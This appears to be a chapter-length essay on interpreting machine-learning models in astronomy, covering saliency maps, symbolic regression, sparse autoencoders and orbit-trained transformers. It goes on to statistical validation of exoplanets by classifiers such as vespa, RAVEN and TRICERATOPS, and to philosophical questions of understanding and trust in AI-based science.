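A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects a network's output. If S is the network's score for "spiral galaxy" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows the size of ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with that pixel's brightness. *What's the Difference?* (2022) used such maps to check how much a classifier of new points of light relied on one of its three input images.

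*Explaining deep learning of galaxy morphology with saliency mapping* (2021) applied the method to bars, the straight bands of stars that cross the centres of many spiral galaxies. *Identifying bars in galaxies using machine learning* (2025) later summarised the main results. The networks had learned to classify galaxy shapes from 61,578 images. A separate program then found highlighted pixels that lay along a line and measured the line's length. These lengths had a correlation of 0.76 with human measurements of the same bars. Nobody had trained the networks to measure bars, so this is good evidence that their answers depended on the bar and not on something in the background. The agreement is far from exact, since the correlation accounts for only 58% of the variation in the human measurements.

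Some maps of influential pixels are harder to interpret. *Removing Astrophysics in 21 cm maps with Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks that estimate astrophysical properties from simulated maps of hydrogen's radio emission. The most influential pixels were mainly in regions with little matter, far from the radiation sources that one might expect to matter most. In *Classification of Spiral Galaxies by Spiral Arm Number using Convolutional Neural Network* (2024), the influence maps for galaxies with an undetermined number of arms highlighted the area around the galaxy. The paper infers that the network based this answer on the absence of clear structure. But the network might have learned to recognise noisy images, in which arms are hard to count. Astronomers could test this by swapping the backgrounds of two images and seeing whether the answers change.

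A saliency map shows which pixels influence a network's output but not which property of those pixels matters. Young blue stars are concentrated in spiral arms, so the map could highlight the arms whether the network responds to their shape or to their colour. The map can also miss important features. If the network needs only one clear arm to classify a galaxy as a spiral, a small change to either arm of a two-armed galaxy may leave the network's score unchanged, in which case neither arm will stand out on the map.

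### Turning a network into an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used it to extract a law of gravity from a network trained on the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies). The training data covered 30 years in half-hour steps.

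For each pair of bodies, the network calculated an interaction from their separation and an adjustable number for each body. It added the interactions on each body and divided the total by that body's number to get its acceleration. This division follows Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration, so the adjustable numbers served as masses. The team also imposed Newton's third law by making the interactions within each pair equal and opposite.

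The trained network predicted accelerations to about 0.2%, and its orbits stayed accurate for several months. A program then tested over a hundred million formulas against the network's interactions, scoring each for accuracy and simplicity. The best was

F = G M₁M₂ / r²,

directed along the line between the two bodies, which is Newton's law. When the team put this formula in place of the network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The masses of Mercury and Venus remained uncertain because neither has a moon for it to pull on, and a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration.

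The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, and it applies to galaxies as well as planets. However, Lemos and colleagues stress that they could recover it only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and the symmetry of space. The data also reflected the law of gravity more cleanly than any telescope's observations do, because they came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations.

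Ting and colleagues think papers on rediscovering Newton's laws have made little difference to astronomy because they rest on an outdated picture of the field. Astronomers studying how galaxies evolve already know the equations for gravity and gas. They want to know how these processes combine over billions of years to produce the galaxies they observe, and a short formula for a force would not tell them that.

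### Searching for features in Euclid's galaxies

In the earlier two-unit network, the sum of the units gave a galaxy's colour and their difference gave its arms, though neither unit alone stood for either property. A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations automatically. It learns to rebuild a network's internal numbers from a longer list of features, only a few of which may be active for any image. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for one thing.

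Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, applied sparse autoencoders to two networks for Euclid images. One, Zoobot, was trained on volunteers' labels for about a million galaxies seen by other telescopes and 170,000 seen by Euclid. The other was trained without labels, by filling in 3 million images with 90% of each hidden. For each feature, they found the volunteers' label that matched it best. Across 64 features from Zoobot, the average correlation was 0.30 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.18 for principal component analysis, the technique behind PRIMO. For the other network, the averages were 0.52 and 0.43. Principal component analysis did better when only the top five features from Zoobot were used.

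Some of Zoobot's features matched nothing in the volunteers' questions, such as dust lanes in discs seen edge-on and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. This is the most promising result, because a feature nobody asked about might lead to a new class of galaxy. The higher correlations for the network trained without labels are less impressive than they look, because its features responded mostly to image faults such as saturated stars, and many of the volunteer labels they matched were for faults. Some features remained hard to interpret.

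If a feature inside a network matches dust lanes, the network contains information about dust lanes, but its classifications might not depend on that information. To find out, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Such tests matter because a model may depend on information its users did not expect. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a case in which this dependence biased estimates of average redshift, which astronomers use to judge distance.

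### Explain the network or build a simpler one?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to relying on explanations of a model that people produce after training it. She argues that such an explanation can't match the model completely. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the model itself. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.

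An explanation can match a model's answers well and still be completely wrong about how the model reaches them. In the earlier test of 1,000 galaxies, the colour network and the arms network gave the same answer for 820. Somebody who wrongly explained the colour network as detecting arms would therefore predict 82% of its answers correctly.

How much an inexact explanation of a model matters depends on what people use it for. The formula that Lemos and colleagues found does not describe their network exactly, since it predicts orbits better than the network does. Astronomers making a claim about gravity can test the formula against orbits and discard the network, but the mismatch would be a problem for anyone who wanted to know when the network would fail. Wu and Walmsley's 64 features have a similar limitation because they account for only about 83% of the variation in Zoobot's internal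 numbers.

Rudin would instead build interpretable models from the start, and rejects the common belief that such models must be less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build one, and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. The case for interpretable models is easiest to make when each input has a meaning of its own, such as a patient's age. It is harder to make for astronomical images, because a single pixel in a galaxy image means very little.

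*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (Wu, 2025) tests such a network on 250,207 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The network could use only four of its 512 features for any one galaxy, and had to combine them in a weighted sum. In a version that estimated the metallicity of a galaxy's gas, two features were enough to reach an error of 0.087 dex, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary network. In separating galaxies with active black holes from those that were forming stars, four features gave an accuracy of 85%. A highly tuned ordinary network had reached 89%, and another kind of model 82%. Wu concludes that interpretability did not reduce accuracy. This is fair for metallicity, but in separating the two types of galaxy, the interpretable network made over a third more mistakes than the highly tuned one.

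The simple final step made one fault easy to see. One of the two metallicity features responded to blue discs seen edge-on and lowered the estimate. Wu attributes this to the survey's optical fibre, which takes in the metal-poor outskirts of a disc seen edge-on but misses them when the same disc is face-on. The network had learned a bias in the labels as well as a fact about galaxies. Astronomers had suspected this bias since 2004, which helped Wu to recognise it. Wu's design makes only the last step interpretable, because the layers that detect a blue, edge-on disc are as opaque as those of any other network.

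### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

A foundation model is a network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Zhao and Ting (2026) argue in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that its defining property is that what it learns carries over to new tasks. They add that clear demonstrations of this are still fairly rare in astronomy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on orbits had learned something that carried over to forces.

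They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable values, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in held-out positions.

The team then adapted the model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 others. Symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

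F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance between planet and star plays no part. For comparison, the team gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar cases it had been given, and its predictions yielded Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues also adapted the model to 100 small artificial tasks where the right answer was a simple function of a planet's true state. The model often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states. The researchers conclude that it had learned rules of thumb instead of a single law.

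The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Symbolic regression returns some formula whatever the data, and all five came from the same adapted model. They show that no simple law fits its predictions, but not that the model contains five laws. The comparison also favours the simple program, which received the masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the model could not have inferred it from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two known forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal their masses. The formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

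In a smaller test, they gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but that did not ensure that they applied it. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

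### Why the force was missing

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code. The model therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

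Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions each network could use. To find out what a network had learned, they checked whether a weighted sum of its internal numbers could reproduce a chosen quantity. With 100 positions, the sum reproduced the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it reproduced the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less well.

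Newton's laws suggest why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

To predict well, a network that receives only the current and previous positions must learn to calculate the acceleration, the only other quantity it needs. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue it.

| Model | What researchers built in | Prediction of orbits | Force |
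|---|---|---|---|
| Network of interacting bodies | Newton's second and third laws | Good for several months | Correct formula extracted |
| Transformer with binned positions | No mechanics | Very accurate | No consistent formula after adaptation |
| Transformer with 100 positions | Continuous space | Better than with two positions | Partly present |
| Transformer with two positions | Continuous space and a limit on memory | Worse than with 100 positions | Almost perfectly present |

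*The orbit experiments used different data and tests, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.*

The network with 100 positions predicted better, so anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less well. The limit of two positions also relies on prior knowledge that Newton's equation depends on acceleration, so researchers studying an unknown law would not know which limit to set. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, they also had to know what to look for, and their network did not produce an equation.

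Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will predict better in situations unlike its training examples. Their own networks would probably fail for the star that loses half its mass, because every training orbit had the same central mass. Even the network with two positions could not have learned how the force depends on that mass.

### When a model gives its reasons in words

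A language model can write an explanation that anyone can read. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to separate real changes in the sky, such as exploding stars, from artefacts such as cosmic rays. For each candidate, the model received a new image, an older one and the difference between them. It also received written instructions and 15 examples from the same survey, with astronomers' explanations.

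Gemini correctly classified 91.9% of candidates from the ATLAS survey, 93.4% from MeerLICHT and 94.1% from Pan-STARRS. Ordinary networks for this task commonly exceed 98%, but they need far more labelled examples and output only a number. Gemini's output also described the images and how interesting the object would be for further observation.

Twelve astronomers rated Gemini's explanations for 200 MeerLICHT candidates on a scale from 0 (a complete invention) to 5 (a perfectly coherent description). The average was above 4, and correct classifications tended to receive higher ratings. Gemini also rated its own explanations, and its low ratings often coincided with wrong classifications. The team raised the accuracy for MeerLICHT from 93.4% to about 96.7% by adding some of the low-rated cases to the examples.

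These ratings show that the descriptions usually fitted the images, but the study did not test whether the features described led to the classification. The instructions put the classification before the explanation. A language model produces its output in order, so if Gemini followed that format, the explanation came too late to affect the classification. Researchers could test the link directly by altering a feature mentioned in an explanation. For example, if the explanation for rejecting a candidate is that it is a streak, they could redraw the streak as a round spot and see whether the classification changes.

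Rudin's objection therefore applies to these explanations as accounts of how Gemini works, but they can still be useful as statements about the image. An astronomer who reads that a source is elongated can check the image without knowing how the model produced that statement. This helps only with the candidates that somebody has time to check.

The study also found that Google had updated the model without changing its basic name. Six months later, accuracy for MeerLICHT had improved to 96.2%. But the astronomers had rated explanations from the earlier version, and the new one might explain its answers differently.

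### What counts as understanding

Hogg and Villar set the strictest standard. They contrast success on held-out data with knowledge of hidden structure, and say that scientists mostly want "semantic rather than operational" understanding. A program that controls a robot arm perfectly succeeds operationally but does not provide semantic understanding. By this standard, astronomers learn nothing about gravity from the model that Vafa and colleagues tested, however well it predicts orbits.

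The philosopher Helen Meskhidze is more optimistic. In *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (2023), she argues that cosmologists can gain understanding from networks when they use them alongside simulations they already understand. For example, a cosmologist could use a neural-network emulator to quickly see how the clustering of matter changes across a thousand neutrino masses. The physics in the simulation explains the trend, because neutrinos move too fast to collect in small clumps, so the cosmologist doesn't need to know how the network works.

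This is convincing where a trusted simulation exists and the emulator reproduces it accurately. It helps less with a network trained directly on galaxy images, since there may be no simulation to supply the reason. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), also argues that link uncertainty, rather than a model's complexity, limits understanding. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* points out that the answer depends on what people mean by the terms. An opaque network can provide some understanding if that means knowing which features go with which types of galaxy, but if it means knowing why, somebody has to find out what the network's answers depend on and connect that to a cause.

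Ting and colleagues propose a standard based on skill, "pragmatic understanding", which they define as the ability to use knowledge, tools and standards of evaluation to achieve scientific aims reliably. It comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. An astronomer has a good deal of it if they know which galaxies Zoobot classifies well, which it confuses and when to ask a person instead. Stuart (2025) notes in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that most philosophers writing about AI have focused on individuals who use it to explain why something happens, though other uses matter just as much.

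### Is a trained network like a simulation?

Ting and colleagues support their proposal by pointing to simulations, which astronomers came to accept after early doubts. But astronomers can experiment with a simulation because somebody wrote down its physics. To find out whether black holes stop large galaxies from forming stars, they can switch off the heating by black holes, run the simulation again and compare the results.

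A network trained on galaxy images has no such switch. Astronomers can make an image redder and see how the output changes, but this does not change the age of the galaxy's stars.

A successful simulation may also be right for the wrong reasons, since IllustrisTNG and SIMBA both produce plausible galaxies using different rules for feedback. But other astronomers can read a simulation's rules, object to a doubtful one and replace it, which they can't do with a rule that nobody has extracted from a network.

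Some networks are much closer to simulations than others. Lemos and colleagues' network has separate parts for forces and masses, and an emulator takes physical quantities as its inputs, so both compare well with simulations. The comparison is weaker for Zoobot or Gemini, which astronomers can learn to use reliably without learning much about why galaxies or exploding stars look as they do.

Pragmatic understanding of a tool can therefore fall well short of understanding the thing it is used to study. An astronomer who understood the orbit model well would know not to trust it after a star had lost half its mass. That knowledge is valuable, but the astronomer would still need Newton's law to know that the planet escapes. In Wu's study, the network showed that edge-on galaxies seemed poor in metals, but it was astronomers who explained why, because they knew how much of each galaxy the fibre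 covered.

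## How a classifier's candidate becomes an accepted planet

Astronomers have an explicit rule for accepting an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, on the basis of a calculated probability. *Transit Searches for Habitable-Zone Exoplanets with Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2026) reports that NASA's Exoplanet Archive listed 6,354 confirmed planets on 21 August 2026. "Confirmed" here covers two kinds of evidence. For some planets, astronomers have measured a mass or some other effect of the planet's gravity. For others, they have only calculated that every other explanation of the signal is very unlikely, and classifiers now do some of those calculations.

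### What a dip in starlight can mean

When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a little of the star's light. This event, a transit, repeats once per orbit. The fraction of light lost is roughly

depth = (planet's radius / star's radius)²,

which is about 1% for Jupiter crossing the Sun and 0.0084% for the Earth. NASA's Kepler space telescope watched nearly 200,000 stars for four years, and its software flagged more than 32,000 possible signals. Astronomers kept about 8,000 for closer study and classed about half of those as possible planets.

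Many of the false signals come from eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. An eclipse usually blocks far more light than a planet would, but light from another star can make the dip look smaller. Suppose that a pair provides 1% of the light the telescope measures, and that an eclipse blocks a tenth of the pair's light. The total falls by 0.1%, just as it would if a planet 3.5 times as wide as the Earth crossed a star like the Sun. The pair may be bound to the star that astronomers are studying, lie far behind it or appear next to it in the sky. A dip can also come from a real planet that orbits a neighbouring star, in which case astronomers have the wrong star and the wrong size for the planet. Changes in a star's own brightness and instrument faults also cause false signals.

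Astronomers can recognise some false positives from clues in the data they already have, and classifiers use the same clues. If every second dip is deeper, or a shallower dip appears between the main ones, two stars are probably eclipsing each other. If the centre of the light shifts during the dip, the signal probably comes from a neighbouring star.

A mass measurement is stronger evidence of whether a candidate is a planet. A planet's gravity makes its star move back and forth slightly, which shifts the lines in the star's spectrum. Astronomers can calculate the planet's mass from the size of this shift. In systems with several planets, they can sometimes detect the planets' pull on one another from transits that come early or late. Mass matters most for large objects, since giant planets, brown dwarfs (bodies between planets and stars in mass) and the smallest stars can all be about the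 size of Jupiter.

Before Kepler, every transit survey required astronomers to measure a candidate's mass from its star's motion before accepting it as a planet, according to *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest* (Morton, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). Most of Kepler's candidates were too small, and their stars too faint, for this measurement. Astronomers therefore began to accept planets by statistical validation, which does not require a measured mass. They calculate the probability of every other cause of the signal and accept the planet if the total is below a threshold, usually 1%.

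### Turning a score into a probability

Astronomers must calibrate a classifier's score before using it as that probability. To do this, they group test signals by score and count the planets in each group. If 80 of 100 signals with scores near 0.9 are planets, a score of 0.9 means an 80% probability that the signal is a planet.

A classifier's mistakes are hardest to count at scores above 0.99, where the count matters most, because they are rare there. Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas (2020), in *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning*, wanted 10,000 test planets but had only 2,274 confirmed ones. They therefore blended pairs of similar real examples to make 10,000 artificial planets and 10,000 artificial false signals. Blending fills the gaps between known examples but adds no information about kinds of object missing from the originals, so they refused to validate candidates that looked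 unlike the training set.

The second step is to account for how common planets and imitators are. For a planet and a single kind of imitator, Bayes' theorem gives

P(planet) = R / (R + k),

where R is how many times likelier the signal is from a planet than from an imitator, and k is the number of imitators for every planet. Suppose R is 50. If the two are equally common, the probability is 50/51, or 98%. If imitators are nine times as common, it is 50/59, or 85%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both effectively assumes the first case, whatever the true proportions are.

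Real estimates of these proportions vary a good deal. Armstrong and colleagues estimated that 3.08% of Kepler's stars had a transiting planet that the telescope could detect, and that 0.48% were eclipsing binaries. Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *RAVEN*, made a similar estimate for TESS, the NASA telescope that followed Kepler and surveys most of the sky. They multiplied the fraction of stars that have such a companion, the chance that it produces a detectable dip, and the chance that a search finds the dip:

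planets: 0.302 × 0.0249 × 0.389 = 0.0029

eclipsing binaries: 0.039 × 0.1978 × 0.956 = 0.0074.

| Assumption | Imitators per planet (k) | P(planet) if R = 50 | R needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, eclipsing binaries only | 0.16 | 99.7% | 15 |
| Equal numbers | 1 | 98% | 99 |
| TESS, eclipsing binaries only | 2.5 | 95% | 250 |
| Nine imitators per planet | 9 | 85% | 891 |

The same signal would pass a 99% threshold on the first line of the table and fail on the others. Part of the difference between Kepler and TESS is real, because TESS misses more small planets. But the researchers also chose different ranges of planet size and orbital period for the two estimates.

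### From vespa to classifiers

Morton and colleagues were the first to validate planets automatically on a large scale. Their program, vespa, describes each dip by its depth, duration and how steep its sides are. It then simulates a population of transiting planets and populations of several kinds of eclipsing stars, and checks how often each population produces a dip of that shape. It multiplies each result by how common that cause is, then divides by the total for all causes to get the probability of each cause.

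The team ran vespa on 7,056 Kepler candidates. For 1,935 of them, the combined probability of the non-planet explanations was below 1%, and 1,284 of these were newly accepted as planets. Another 428 candidates were probably not planets. Even if every probability was right, a 1% limit allows an average of up to about 19 false planets among the 1,935, though the number should be smaller because many candidates were well below the limit.

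Morton and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation on an incomplete list can still be wrong, as with the simulations of Sagittarius A*. They added two artificial causes to the list to cover dips that were unusually long or had unusually steep sides, and assumed that each would account for about ten signals among Kepler's 200,000 stars. They chose that number by judgement because nobody can measure how common unknown causes are.

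By 2020, validation accounted for more than 30% of the roughly 4,000 known exoplanets, and most of those validations came from the program vespa. Armstrong and colleagues thought it risky for so much of the catalogue to depend on one program. They trained four kinds of classifier on Kepler signals that astronomers had already labelled, using the shape of each dip and 38 measurements of the signal and its star. In a held-out test, 98.4% of the signals that their main classifier classified as planets had been labelled as planets, and it found 99.5% of the labelled planets. After excluding doubtful cases, the team validated 50 new planets and checked each with vespa.

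The results were less reassuring for candidates that other astronomers had studied through spectra. The main classifier gave 44 real planets an average probability of 71% of being planets, and three brown dwarfs an average of 91%. All three brown dwarfs were below the 99% threshold, but a ranking by score would have put them ahead of many planets.

*ExoMiner* (2021) describes a neural network with separate branches for the different checks that human experts make, such as looking for a second eclipse. Astronomers can remove a branch and see how the score changes. The paper validated 301 of 1,922 Kepler candidates as planets. According to Liu, later work added 69 more by also considering whether a star had several candidates. A second candidate at the same star makes both more believable, because false signals rarely occur twice at one star and planets often have neighbours.

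Armstrong and colleagues' results support this argument, though less strongly than they seem to. Their classifiers received no information about other candidates, yet the median probability was 99.4% for candidates in systems with several and 1.3% for those on their own. But the training labels included previously validated planets, and earlier astronomers had used the same argument to validate more than 800 planets.

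### Testing each false cause separately

RAVEN depends much less on earlier verdicts. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues simulated the dips in starlight caused by planets and by seven kinds of false positive, including eclipsing binaries and planets around stars other than the target, and added them to real TESS measurements. Rare causes can therefore have as many examples as common ones, though the simulations still have to resemble real systems. An eighth false-positive class contains observed signals, caused mainly by noise and by stars' own changes in brightness.

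For each false cause, RAVEN uses two classifiers to estimate the probability that the signal comes from a planet rather than from that cause. It averages the two estimates and adjusts the result for how common each cause is. To validate a candidate, astronomers require a probability above 99% against each of the seven simulated causes. The threshold for the noise class is lower, at 90%, because nobody knows how common such signals are in every search. The candidate must also be less than eight times as wide as the Earth.

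Passing all the separate tests does not guarantee an overall probability of 99%, although Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues call the tests conservative. If a planet is 99 times as probable as each of seven alternatives, its overall probability is 99/(99 + 7), or 93%. To guarantee 99%, it would have to be 693 times as probable as each one. One or two alternatives are usually much more probable than the rest, so the shortfall should be smaller than in this example. The team says that RAVEN does not calculate the overall probability, and plans to explore a method that compares all the causes together.

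RAVEN was tested on 1,361 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified: 705 planets, 630 false positives and 26 false alarms from noise or similar causes. With a threshold of 50%, it classified 87% of them correctly, or 91% when planets larger than those in its training set were excluded. With a threshold of 90% and the same exclusion, 97% of the candidates it accepted were planets, but it found only 66% of the planets. Only 210 of the 705 planets passed a 99% threshold, so failing to reach it is poor evidence that a candidate is not a planet.

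Twelve false positives scored above 90%, and nine of them were eclipsing binaries. Five of the twelve had probabilities of about 99% or more and apparent sizes at least 12 times the Earth's, so the size limit would have excluded them. That limit came from earlier cases rather than from the classifiers. In those cases, astronomers had validated large objects that turned out not to be planets.

RAVEN's classifiers also tended to overstate the probability of a planet in three of the eight comparisons, mainly at high scores. The team considers the effect unimportant, which is reasonable for ranking candidates. It matters more at a threshold of 99%, where a true probability of 98% would mean twice as many mistakes as the rule allows.

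### When methods disagree

Armstrong and colleagues found "concerning discrepancies" between their classifiers and vespa for many candidates beyond the 50 they validated. On closer study, they usually favoured the classifiers' results, but they advised against relying on either method alone until someone could explain the differences.

A larger disagreement appeared in November 2026, when Al Zaman, Crossfield and colleagues published *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation*. It studied 187 Kepler planets and candidates in or near the habitable zone, where a planet might have liquid water on its surface. The study used newer measurements of the stars and the validation program TRICERATOPS, which compares 18 possible causes of a signal. A planet counts as validated in TRICERATOPS if the combined probability of all false causes is below 1.5% and the probability that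 the signal comes from a neighbouring star is below 0.1%.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Validated | 9 |
| Likely planet | 43 |
| Likely signal from a neighbouring star | 37 |
| Undecided | 89 |
| No result, because data on surrounding stars were unavailable | 9 |

The Archive listed 108 of the 187 as confirmed, so at least 90 confirmed planets did not meet the threshold. For eight of them, the probability of a false cause was above 50%. The results also differed widely from vespa's. Al Zaman and colleagues, citing later advice from Morton and others, note that astronomers should no longer use vespa for validation.

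These 90 planets may still be real. Most planets in the sample have long orbits, so Kepler recorded few transits, and a weak signal can leave the false-positive probability far from both 0 and 1. In some cases the program also lacked basic data about nearby stars and assumed that they were like the Sun. Al Zaman and colleagues used the program to decide which objects most need further observation, not to change their status. The eight with probabilities above 50% deserve attention first, because the program calculated that their signals are more likely to have another cause than to come from a planet.

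### Why a second calculation may add little

An astronomer could multiply the results of two methods if they gave independent evidence. Suppose that imitators are nine times as common as planets, and that each method finds that a planet would be 50 times as likely as an imitator to produce a given signal. If the evidence is independent, the combined ratio is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the probability that the signal is a planet is 2,500/2,509, or 99.6%. But if both methods measured only the shape of the same dip, the second adds nothing, and the probability stays at 50/59, or 85%.

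Agreement between vespa and the classifiers of Armstrong and colleagues is closer to the second case. Both used Kepler's measurements of the same dips, and vespa had supplied the labels for about half of the known Kepler planets. Disagreement is more informative, since it shows that the classifiers did not simply reproduce vespa's results. Agreement still helps rule out a programming mistake in one method, but is only weak evidence of robustness.

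Armstrong and colleagues' main classifier gave nine signals a more than 99% probability of being planets, but each was the second, shallower eclipse of a pair of stars whose main eclipse Kepler's software had already found. The software had apparently removed the main eclipse before measuring what was left, which hid the best clue that two stars were involved. Any method that used those measurements could have made the same mistake. The nine signals were not accepted as planets, because astronomers had already left them off their list of candidates.

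New observations can add evidence that another calculation can't. Suppose that all the imitators in the example are eclipsing pairs far behind the star, and that a sharp image rules out 90% of them. That leaves 0.9 imitators for every planet instead of 9, and the probability that the candidate is a planet rises from 85% to 98%. Liu reports that vespa gave false-positive probabilities below 0.2% for three planets of the star TOI-700, and that astronomers supported this with sharp images and checks on where the light came from.

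For the habitable-zone planets, Al Zaman and colleagues calculate that one transit observed with a planned three-metre space telescope would give a signal about 1.8 times as clear as the signal from all four years of Kepler data. The observation would also show more precisely which star had dimmed.

### Planets that astronomers took back

Follow-up observations have overturned some validations. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues cite work from 2017 that reclassified validated planets as false positives and recommended validating only objects less than eight times Earth's width. Both RAVEN and TRICERATOPS use this limit. K2-399 b had also been validated as a planet, but in 2024 astronomers identified it as an eclipsing pair bound to another star. When Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues later ran RAVEN on the signal, the planet explanation was weakest against this alternative.

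Astronomers can also correct the list using old data alone. Armstrong and colleagues found two signals that the Archive listed as confirmed planets, although they almost certainly came from other stars. The main evidence against them was the position of the light, which the team had included in the calculation separately from the classifiers' scores.

### Which parts of the standard are conventions?

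In practice, astronomers' standard for a validated planet has four parts: a threshold, a list of alternative causes, outside checks and the option to withdraw the planet later. The threshold is the part most set by convention. Nothing about planets requires 99%, and TRICERATOPS uses 98.5%, which its developers chose after testing it on 68 planets and 68 false positives. By the earlier reasoning about telescope time, a 99% threshold makes sense if a false planet is judged to do 99 times as much harm as a missed one.

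Astronomers studying how common planets are may prefer a different rule, because a 99% rule would discard ten candidates with a probability of 90% each. If the probabilities are well calibrated, they could count those ten as nine planets. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues suggest including candidates above 90% in such studies, since only 2.8% of such candidates in their test were false positives.

The list of causes is partly a convention too. RAVEN treats a planet around the star's companion as a false positive, while vespa left this possibility out. But whether a cause occurs is a matter of fact, and leaving out a real one can make the calculated probability meaningless. Pagés Navarrete (2026), in *Are habitable-zone TESS Objects of Interest really there?*, found four TESS candidates whose stars had all dimmed within three hours of one another. All four were on the same camera, and 45% of 3,995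 other stars on the same detectors had dimmed too, compared with a typical 8%. The dips came from the instrument. A program that compared only planets and eclipsing stars could not have identified this cause, however carefully it was calibrated.

Outside checks and withdrawal depend least on convention because they use evidence that the original calculation did not have, but someone has to make the observations. The Archive can mark a planet as disputed without removing it, and Liu notes that it has done so for Kepler-186 f, an Earth-sized planet in its star's habitable zone. Most of Kepler's small planets orbit stars that are still too faint for astronomers to measure the planets' masses, so a false planet among them could stay on the list for many years.

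## Who answers for a result when software does the analysis

Few astronomers repeat the work that put a planet on the Exoplanet Archive's list. Most users of the list accept it on trust, as they do nearly everything they haven't measured themselves.

Large collaborations depend on trust even more. When a collaboration measures how strongly matter clumps, one person calibrates the camera, another measures the shapes of galaxies, another writes the simulations, and none of them could check all the others' work. Suppose a result depends on 30 such pieces of work, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that all 30 are sound is only 74%. If colleagues' checks catch four out of five mistakes, that chance rises to 94%, but only if the people who report doing the checks really did them.

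### Trusting people and relying on tools

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) uses "necessary trust view" for the idea that science can't work without relationships of trust. She accepts this view and says that most philosophers who study collective research do too. Trust here has a moral side. Astronomers are disappointed if a detector they relied on fails, but they are betrayed if a colleague invents the calibration. Only someone who can answer for their actions can betray anyone, so on this view it makes sense to trust people but only to rely on tools.

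Astronomers also trust each other to make acceptable choices. An asteroid search keeps only candidates that score above a threshold, and whoever sets that threshold is deciding how many real asteroids to lose to get a shorter list. Colleagues who use the list can ask that person to defend the choice.

Koskinen doesn't object to astronomers using instruments they don't fully understand. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and an astronomer who doesn't understand a camera's electronics can likewise trust the people who designed them, provided those people know how the camera works and followed accepted procedures.

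Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails for opaque machine learning. If a network is opaque even to its makers, nobody knows everything that bears on whether its output is right, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for that output. Astronomers then have no person to trust for the result. The network may also contain trade-offs that nobody can defend as decisions, because nobody chose them. For example, a galaxy classifier might score better in training by neglecting rare red spirals.

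One possible answer is to treat the scientist and the software as parts of a larger system. The philosopher Ronald Giere described the Hubble Space Telescope as part of a system of people, computers and instruments in which only the people are responsible. Koskinen says this works for ordinary equipment because it is someone's job to know whether each piece is functioning. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard count a person and a tool as a single knower if the person would notice something going wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice a classifier labelling a seagull as a toaster but might miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor the tool, since people don't monitor their own memories either. But historians don't accept a recollection as proof without evidence that others can examine, and Koskinen thinks an opaque model may be unable to provide any.

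Her argument applies only when a result's justification depends on the model. Like Duede, she sees no problem if the model only suggests an idea.

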